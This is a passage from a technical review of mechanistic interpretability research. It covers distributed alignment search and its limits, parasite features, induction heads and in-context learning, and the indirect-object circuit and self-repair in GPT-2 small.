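For the input (1, 1), the sum is 1.88 and the answer is yes. For every other input, the sum is at most 1.28 and the answer is no. Suppose u1 stands for the first input and u2 for the second. This mapping fails when we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap u1. In the algorithm, the swap changes the first input to 1, and the second is already 1, so the answer is yes. In the network, u1 becomes 0.60 and u2 stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is no.

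The network does keep both inputs, but the pair (u1, u2) is (x1, x2) rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, the coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and after we rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is yes. The first test failed only because we had assumed that each variable lines up with a unit.

With only two units it is easy to spot the right rotation. In a larger network, distributed alignment search learns it from examples:

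1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates to give each variable of the algorithm.
2. Start with any rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output under the matching intervention, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

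Only the rotation changes during this search. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task, with a random vector for each object. The network solved the task perfectly, even for vectors it had not seen in training. With 16 units per layer and 8 coordinates set aside for each variable, distributed alignment search found B1 and B2 in the first layer with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The closest mapping that used whole units scored 73%, and a direct search through groups of neighbouring units reached at most 60%. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation. In the third layer, even the best rotation scored 50%, which is chance. This may be because the network has already combined the two comparisons by then, much as the hand-built one does in its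 second layer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested other algorithms. One computes only B1 as a separate step and does everything else at once. It scored up to 99%, but it is the gate algorithm with B2 left out of the description, so it is hardly an alternative. Another stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the end. It scored about 50% in every layer. The network might still have stored "the first pair matches" as separate records of the two objects, so they looked for a record of the first object inside the coordinates for B1. They again got about 50%.

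This extra check gave a different result for BERT, an early transformer language model that they tested on pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm has a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and they found it with 100% accuracy using a rotation. But the same coordinates could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word. So the coordinates stored something closer to the pair of words than to the relation between them, which shows that 100% accuracy can leave it unclear what a variable contains.

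As a control, they ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. The score stayed at chance for small networks but rose when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a very wide random layer has so many directions that some happen to work.

### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough mapping

A rotation is a modest change of viewpoint, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits mappings to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the definition is nearly empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

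- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If all five hold, the network implements every algorithm that solves the task, because for each algorithm some reversible mapping makes the two agree on every interchange intervention.

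The second and third assumptions roughly explain why. If a layer's activations identify the input, a mapping can use them to compute any variable, including one that the network never computes. And if every answer has activations that lead to it, the mapping can respond to a swap by choosing activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to encode the input and turn the chosen activations into an answer.

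The assumptions are fairly mild for language models, though not for every network. The hand-built gate network violates the second assumption, because h1 and h2 are both 0 whether the inputs are two 0s or two 1s.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of a machine with two inner parts. D1 checks whether the first pair matches, and D2 works out the final answer from all four objects in one step. The output copies D2, and nothing reads D1. No part checks the second pair separately, but D1 and D2 are equal exactly when that pair matches, so a mapping can define B2 as "D1 equals D2". Setting B1 to 1 would then require fixing D1 at 1 and replacing D2 with a rule that depends only on the second pair. If we count this as a legitimate intervention, the machine implements the three gates.

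Sutter, Minder and colleagues then tested how easily such mappings can be learned. They repeated the same-or-different experiment, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. Accuracy had fallen sharply in the third layer with rotations, but it was close to perfect in all three layers with the more flexible mapping, so the apparent location of the gates depended on the type of mapping. The most flexible mapping still scored over 80% on an untrained network.

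They also used Pythia language models and sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. A flexible mapping nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and did so perfectly before any training. The scores for the two smaller models fell after training. These experiments go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. It is hard to see how an untrained model could implement an algorithm for a task it can't do, so in these cases the success must come largely from the mapping.

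The dilemma of the title is that some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, which a rotation would miss, but allowing every non-linear mapping makes the test too easy to pass. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the field never settled how powerful a probe should be. Sun and Toneva draw the moderate conclusion that causal abstraction is necessary for a valid interpretation but needs other criteria alongside it. Exhaustive enumeration on a small network that computes XOR, described under "Many circuits for one behaviour", shows that several algorithms can fit one network even without such elaborate mappings.

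### Admissible mappings, generalisation and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but keep the definition. On their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping, however strange, satisfies the commuting condition. Such a mapping still gives control in principle, since it specifies how to alter the network to get any result that the algorithm predicts. But it may not give a good explanation, and they think this is why people resist saying that the machine with D1 and D2 uses three gates.

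They argue that it would be hard to want a better explanation than this for one fixed network on one complete list of inputs. But we almost always want to use a sample of what a system does to predict the rest, including how it will behave after more training. Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the three-gate algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to manage with arrows too. This prediction depends on arrows feeding into the same internal comparison that faces did. It would fail if "the second pair matches" were a pattern that only our mapping could pick out.

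A variable that a rotation can isolate is easy for later layers to read, so the network is more likely to use it on new inputs. This is a reason to restrict the admissible mappings, though it doesn't imply that one type is right for every system. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear mappings helped predict how a model would do on changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. But linear mappings can be too narrow. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have been found to store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction, and no rotation can separate the two.

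The experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues partly support this reply. When they trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. They too conclude that generalisation should be crucial to this kind of analysis. However, their mappings did work on new sentences of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set isn't enough to detect a mapping that carries out the algorithm itself. The new inputs have to differ in some way that is irrelevant to the algorithm, and researchers have to decide which differences to try.

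Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that the strange mappings were strikingly hard to find, and that even deep reversible networks could not learn them. On the same-or-different task, this holds for only one of the three algorithms tested, the one that stores the identity of the first object. Its score stayed at about 50%, while flexible mappings for the other two were easy enough to learn.

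The hand-built network is an exact implementation as long as the inputs are 0s and 1s. With other numbers, it goes wrong if both pairs differ but one gap is more than 199 times the other, because 1% of the large gap is then larger than 1.99 times the small one. So the claim that the network implements the three gates applies to a stated set of inputs, as does a claim that a circuit is faithful.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

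Restricting mappings to rotations doesn't remove every false positive. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in which an intervention has exactly the predicted effect, but through a normally dormant pathway.

A made-up model with three activations shows how this can happen. The input x is either −1 or 1. The model sets p = x, q = 0 and r = x, and its output is r + 2q. It ignores p, and q is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through r. Now run the model on x = −1 and swap in activations from a run on x = 1:

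| What we swap | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| p | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| q | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| r | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between p and q | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Swapping p or q alone does nothing. But if we swap the coordinate along the direction halfway between the p and q axes, the output changes to 1, just as if x had changed. This happens because the two runs differ in p, so the swap moves q away from 0 for the first time, and the output depends on q. Distributed alignment search could select this direction and score 100%, although the model never uses it to carry x. Makelov and colleagues conclude that one needs further evidence that a direction is faithful, not that patching directions is useless.

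Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such interventions are not necessarily wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that a direction that carries a variable may lie partly in the null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore. If so, finding an ignored part doesn't show that the whole direction is spurious.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues think the problem extends beyond the null space. Suppose one direction in a model separates inputs by some property, and another, unrelated direction affects the output. A mapping can join the two so that swapping the property changes the output. They call the result a parasite feature. The model needn't ignore the first direction, and the second needn't be dormant. With a parasite feature, the model may not use the property for this output at all, whereas in the illusion above it did pass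 x to the output and the mapping only got the route wrong.

In their clearest case, they looked for a deliberately absurd algorithm, "masculine subject, singular verb; feminine subject, plural verb", in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. English verbs agree with the subject's number, not its gender. The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, which could stretch them as well as turn them. With it, they found a "gender" coordinate that strongly affected the verb, even though the model doesn't follow the rule.

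They also proved that such an invertible linear mapping must exist if three conditions hold. Some direction must separate the inputs by the property, and some direction must steer the output. The gap between the two groups of inputs must also be large enough, compared with the spread within each group, that a swap between groups changes the output and a swap within a group does not. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers pure rotations.

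Unlike the gender rule, carrying the 1 in addition is a plausible hypothesis, and *MIB*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, includes it. *MIB* has separate tasks for finding the circuit for a behaviour and for finding where a model represents a given variable of a proposed algorithm. The carry is one such variable. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11 and a 1 carries over, whereas in 18 + 11 = 29 nothing carries over. If we could find the carry in a model and replace its value in the first sum with its value from the second, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

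Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one with their slightly more flexible mapping. They then moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the mapping had picked out and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. When they did the same for the real rule about singular and plural subjects, the two directions could be lined up, with singular subjects already in the region that produced singular verbs.

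Removing the plane from the activations lowered the model's accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%, so the chosen plane may matter slightly, but the model doesn't depend on it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the same separation between sums to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which would be odd if the mapping had found the model's own carry.

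Their argument assumes that the two directions are unrelated in the model's own computation. They don't formally define "unrelated", and the assumption is easier to accept for gender and verb number than for a carry and the tens digit. The model may also compute a carry somewhere else. Even so, a method could apparently score well on this part of *MIB* by constructing a carry that the model doesn't use, and interchange-intervention accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

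## Induction heads: a copying rule carried out by two attention heads

Researchers found induction heads by starting with a network's weights, whereas for the same-or-different task they started with an algorithm and looked for it in a network. Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks, and worked out that some of its heads continue repeated text by a simple rule: find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. The rule works for any token, even in sequences that never occurred in training.

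Suppose the text is "Nathan met Mary. Nathan". The model splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan", and has just reached the second "N":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | N | athan | met | Mary | . | N |
| Token before it | none | N | athan | met | Mary | . |

The current token is "N". Only position 2 comes straight after an "N", and it contains "athan", so the rule predicts "athan". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-2 does something like this. Given only "N", it predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy", but it gives "athan" a much higher probability if "Nathan" appeared earlier.

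A head in the first layer of an ordinary transformer can't follow this rule. Its score for a pair of positions depends only on what those two positions contain, and position 2 doesn't yet contain anything about the "N" before it. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads copied earlier tokens, but only to places where the training data made them a plausible next word.

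### How two heads carry out the rule

An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies x_i by W_Q to get a query and x_j by W_K to get a key, and the dot product of the two is the score for attending from i to j. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, A_ij. The head then adds up the values W_V x_j, weighted by A_ij, and multiplies the sum by W_O. Only two products of these matrices matter (leaving out a scaling constant):

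```
W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K      score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j
W_OV = W_O W_V       output(i)   = sum over j of A_ij · W_OV x_j
```

W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there.

In Elhage and colleagues' model, a previous-token head in the first layer attends mainly from each position to the one before. Its W_OV writes the previous token's identity into a separate subspace of the residual stream, so position 2 holds both "athan" and a record that "N" came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from the record of the preceding token and its queries from the current token. The query for "N" at position 6 therefore matches the key at position 2, and the head attends there. Its W_OV then copies "athan", which raises that token's logit.

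We can write the match as a single matrix. If W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the part of the induction head's score that depends on the previous-token head is:

```
W = W_Eᵀ · W_QK (induction head) · W_OV (previous-token head) · W_E
```

W has a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible preceding token. The rule needs large numbers on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. If the diagonal entries were 10 and all the others 0, position 2 would score 10 and the other five positions 0. The softmax would then give position 2 over 99.9% of the attention.

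Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. In Q-composition, the output enters the queries. In V-composition, it enters the values, so the two heads act like one combined head that moves information in two hops. Ablating all the V-composition in the two-layer model had little effect.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" checked this account using the eigenvalues of W, the matrix for matching, and of the matrix for copying. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, as matching and copying both require. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. The researchers had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition, which could have been just as strong with negative eigenvalues, so the check wasn't circular. Still, it isn't quite a proof, because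 a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

A bug was later found in the code that measured composition. The corrected figures still show the link to the previous-token head, but they also show that two of the induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

A head's "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are paths through the weights, not subgraphs found by ablation. For a first-layer head, their matrices are W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U turns the final stream into logits. The QK circuit of an induction head also includes a path through the previous-token head, so W contains weights from both heads. The proposed subgraph consists of the two heads and the edges connecting them to each other, the tokens and the output. Reading the weights suggests this subgraph, but measuring how much of the behaviour it accounts for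 requires an intervention.

### Shifting the query instead of the key

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model can also implement the same rule by doing arithmetic on positions, if it stores them in the residual stream. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 does this. An earlier head attends from the current token to previous copies of the same token and copies their position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy.

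| | Shifting the key | Shifting the query |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier head attends to | the previous token | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It copies | the token's identity | the token's position |
| In the example | position 2 receives "N came before" | position 6 receives "there was an N at 1" |
| The induction head then matches | "N" with "N came before" | position 1 + 1 with position 2 |

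A matrix can easily shift a position if the model represents positions as sine and cosine waves, because moving one step is then a rotation.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) writes out both constructions, and that paper says that earlier work had found both in two-layer attention-only models. This can't be true of the models that Elhage and Olsson and their colleagues trained, which use positions to compute attention but never add them to the residual stream. Attention-only models with ordinary position embeddings could use either construction. GPT-2 seems to use the first one too, since *Talking Heads* (2024) studies K-composition between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5. (In the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, induction heads help signal a name's position rather than copy the name.)

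Interventions could distinguish the two constructions. If we changed the position stored at the second "N" from 1 to 3, a head that shifts the query would attend to position 4 and predict "Mary". A head that shifts the key doesn't use a stored position in this way. To redirect it, we would have to change the record at position 4 from "met came before" to "N came before", and it would then split its attention between "athan" and "Mary". The two constructions carry out the same algorithm if we describe it as "find the earlier copy and predict what followed", but different algorithms if we include the intermediate quantities, because one uses a preceding token and the other uses a position.

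Other constructions are possible. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

```
new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)
```

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This lets a single layer follow the rule without a previous-token head. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) proves that a transformer with no positional encoding can follow the rule with three layers, using the extra layer to work out the positions first. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that trained models learn them.

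### Passing the test without the two-head circuit

It is much harder to trace the weights once a model has MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. Their test uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. A head has to do two things:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. The score is the average share of its attention that goes there.
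- Copying: it raises the logit of the token it attends to. The score compares this with how much it raises other tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The tokens are random so that a head can't pass just by copying words that often follow the current one.

In small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score correlated well with a measure of K-composition computed from the weights, so the two definitions cover mostly the same heads there. But a head that shifts its query can also pass the prefix-matching test, as can a head in the altered one-layer architecture. Passing the test therefore shows that the head follows the rule on random tokens, but not how the model computes where to attend.

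An induction head may also do other things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that also attended to matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Its copying score was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers process its output further. Another head scored 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying. It was given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads apply the same rule to features more abstract than tokens, but couldn't trace the weights to check.

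Even in a two-layer model, the simple two-head account can leave out a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied an attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and picked out one previous-token head and two induction heads by their attention patterns. They then used path patching to keep only the paths in the simple account:

- The values and queries of the induction heads get the token at their own position directly, without going through any first-layer head.
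- Their keys get information only through the previous-token head.

Every other path into the induction heads carried information from a random text instead. The researchers measured how much this changed the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token less probability. On their scale, 0% is as bad as feeding the induction heads entirely from the random text, and 100% means the loss on every token is unchanged.

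| Restricted input | Simple account | After the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The revision accounted for several first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position, which gives the induction heads a second copy of the token to read. Adding these paths raised the score a lot for the values and queries. For the keys, the revision included all the first-layer heads but only the one preceding token, and the score hardly rose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that tokens further back also matter. This makes sense for real text, where a word like "the" or "New" may have been followed by several words, and matching two or three tokens helps to choose between them.

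Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported higher figures for similar models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head would cause. Replacing the induction head's attention with the simple rule recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens added another 10%. Scherlis changed only where each head attends, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also restricted what the heads read. They also counted the absolute change on every token, so improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel out worse results on others. Their 28.2% covers everything the two heads contribute on web text, so it doesn't mean that most of the copying happens in some other way.

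### In-context learning: the view of 2022

Much of the interest in induction heads came from the larger claim that they explain most in-context learning. This term can mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model does the next one without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly, to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

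They followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed roughly constant. (A gain of 0.4 nats typically makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable.) Heads that pass the prefix-matching test appeared in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models didn't develop these heads or show the abrupt rise.

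The predictions also changed as they would if the models had started using the copying rule. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, a model got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two experiments gave more than correlational evidence. In the first, one-layer models with the altered keys also showed the jump, and two-layer models with them showed it earlier. In the second, the researchers ablated heads one at a time in the small models. Almost all the in-context learning in the small models without MLP blocks seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP blocks, and they did not ablate heads in the large models.

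"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its case for large models as preliminary and indirect. The jump might be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads might be only one result. The paper also used at most 15 training snapshots of each large model, so the heads and the jump could have appeared at somewhat different times.

### What later ablations found

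In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had described since 2022. A function vector is a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving a word's opposite. To find the heads that carry it, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for one task. They then replaced the head's output with this average while the model processed examples with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

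Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads tended to have high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile. Ablating heads by induction score alone could therefore remove some function-vector heads, so when Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top heads on one measure, they excluded any that were in the top 2% on the other.

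In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. Olsson and colleagues had measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. The older and newer evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to, because much of the disagreement comes from calling both behaviours "in-context learning".

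The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. They chose and tested the heads on different tasks, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Their induction score also leaves out copying, which is half of Olsson and colleagues' definition, and some heads in large models match prefixes but lower the logit of the token they attend to.

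Induction heads might also matter during training, which ablating them in the finished model wouldn't show. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many of them had started with high induction scores that later fell. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction heads may help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads, but they didn't test this by removing induction heads during training.

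On tasks closer to copying, induction heads can still account for nearly all of a model's performance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to pick up from the context. When all the induction heads were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

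How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on its architecture and on how far into a text it is. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a "grown" model, which gained layers during training, and a "looped" model, which runs some of its layers more than once. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, but when more heads were removed, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. Function-vector heads also mattered more for predicting the next token early in a text, after the first few tokens. Their effect then levelled off, while the effect of induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens and eventually exceeded it in the grown and looped models.

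## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads can copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, even in random text. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a behaviour closer to ordinary language use. Some of the heads they found were induction heads, but these served a different purpose.

In the earlier example, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because "Mary" is the indirect object. They made sentences of this kind from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects and with either name first. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable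 as the wrong one.

This score ignores every word except the two names, and the right name had an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-2 small could continue the sentence with any word, and only the correct name counted as a success. The model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 similar prompts but failed on 42 of the 45 where the object was "the keys", possibly because "the keys to" is often followed by "the car" or "the house". The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe explains how the model ranks one name above the other, but it doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all.

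### Three steps and seven classes of heads

The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out, and sort them into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from 0.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
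|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repeat and its place |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | signals the repeat and its place |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
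| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | mostly the names | matters mainly when the name movers are missing |

The signal begins at the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and copy its position. The induction heads get the same information indirectly, by matching the second "John" with the information that the previous-token heads wrote at "went". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") then copy the signal to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the name movers. As a result, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

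The heads fit the last two steps of the algorithm better than the first, which is to list the names. A duplicate-token head detects a repeat but doesn't list the names. Wang and colleagues also don't trace what makes the name movers attend to names rather than to a word like "store". Their ablation would probably not reveal any heads responsible for this, because it replaces activations with averages taken within each template, and those averages still reflect where the names are.

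### Finding the heads by path patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. With ordinary activation patching, changing one head also changes every later head that reads its output, so the result mixes many routes. Path patching measures the effect of a head on one chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of some later heads:

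1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the chosen head its value from the three-name version, and hold every other head at its original value.
3. Record what the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.
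5. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 cuts off any route through them. The MLP blocks are not held fixed, so a "direct" connection between two heads may run through several of them.

Patching the path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the final residual stream lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching the path from 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Patching shows which heads matter but not what they do, so Wang and colleagues tested their function separately. The first three heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To test copying, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block and multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix and then by the matrix that produces logits. For each of these three heads, the name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20%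 for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 passed the same test when the sign of the result was reversed.

Next, they used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then found the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads by patching the induction heads' keys. Wang and colleagues found no head that significantly affected the induction heads' queries in this task, although GPT-2 had also seemed able to do induction by shifting the query instead of the key.

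The evidence is weaker for the early heads. Wang and colleagues showed that the duplicate-token heads attend to repeated tokens in random text, but ran out of time to examine the weights to confirm that these heads copy positions.

### Avoiding a place or avoiding a name

In the algorithm, the second step discards a name. In the model, the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for where it stood earlier. Wang and colleagues separated the two by running the original sentence while giving the S-inhibition heads their values from other sentences. The sentences below are examples of each kind:

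| Sentence that supplies the values | Repeated name | Where it stood earlier | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

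A negative number means the model prefers "John". Reversing only the name signal halves the logit difference, but reversing only the place signal changes the answer to "John". All six results are close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name.

The place signal probably records how far back the first "John" is rather than its position in the whole text. When Wang and colleagues used values from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John", the logit difference hardly changed.

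Roughly, the model discards the repeated name. More precisely, it combines two methods, one that avoids a particular name wherever it appears and one that avoids a particular position whatever name is there. Both methods give the same answer on every sentence in the task, so the model's answers alone could not have distinguished them.

The induction heads contribute to the place signal. In the IOI circuit, they work more like pointers than copying heads, because the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the first "John". In their usual role, they would attend from the second "John" to "went" and raise the logit of "went". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do copy in this way on repeated random tokens.

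To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the values of the induction and duplicate-token heads with their values from sentences with a different place signal. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Changing the repeated name but not its place caused less than 8% of that drop. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name itself directly from the second "John", since they attend there. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how an induction head's output encodes a position.

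### Heads that the algorithm doesn't mention

The negative name movers are not part of any of the three steps. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary", but they make "Mary" less likely. Without them, the circuit's logit difference is 4.07, higher than the full model's 3.56. They belong in the circuit because it is meant to match the model, not to do the task as well as possible. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

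Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers to check for other heads like them. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the damaged model, they found that several other heads now contributed much more to the answer, and they added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit. Only four of these closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mainly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

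The intact and damaged models therefore carry out the last step of the same algorithm with different heads. Whether the backup heads are part of the circuit depends on whether the circuit should explain only the model's normal behaviour or also its behaviour after an intervention.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and asked whether the effect occurred beyond their task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, using values from unrelated text as replacements, and found the effect there too.

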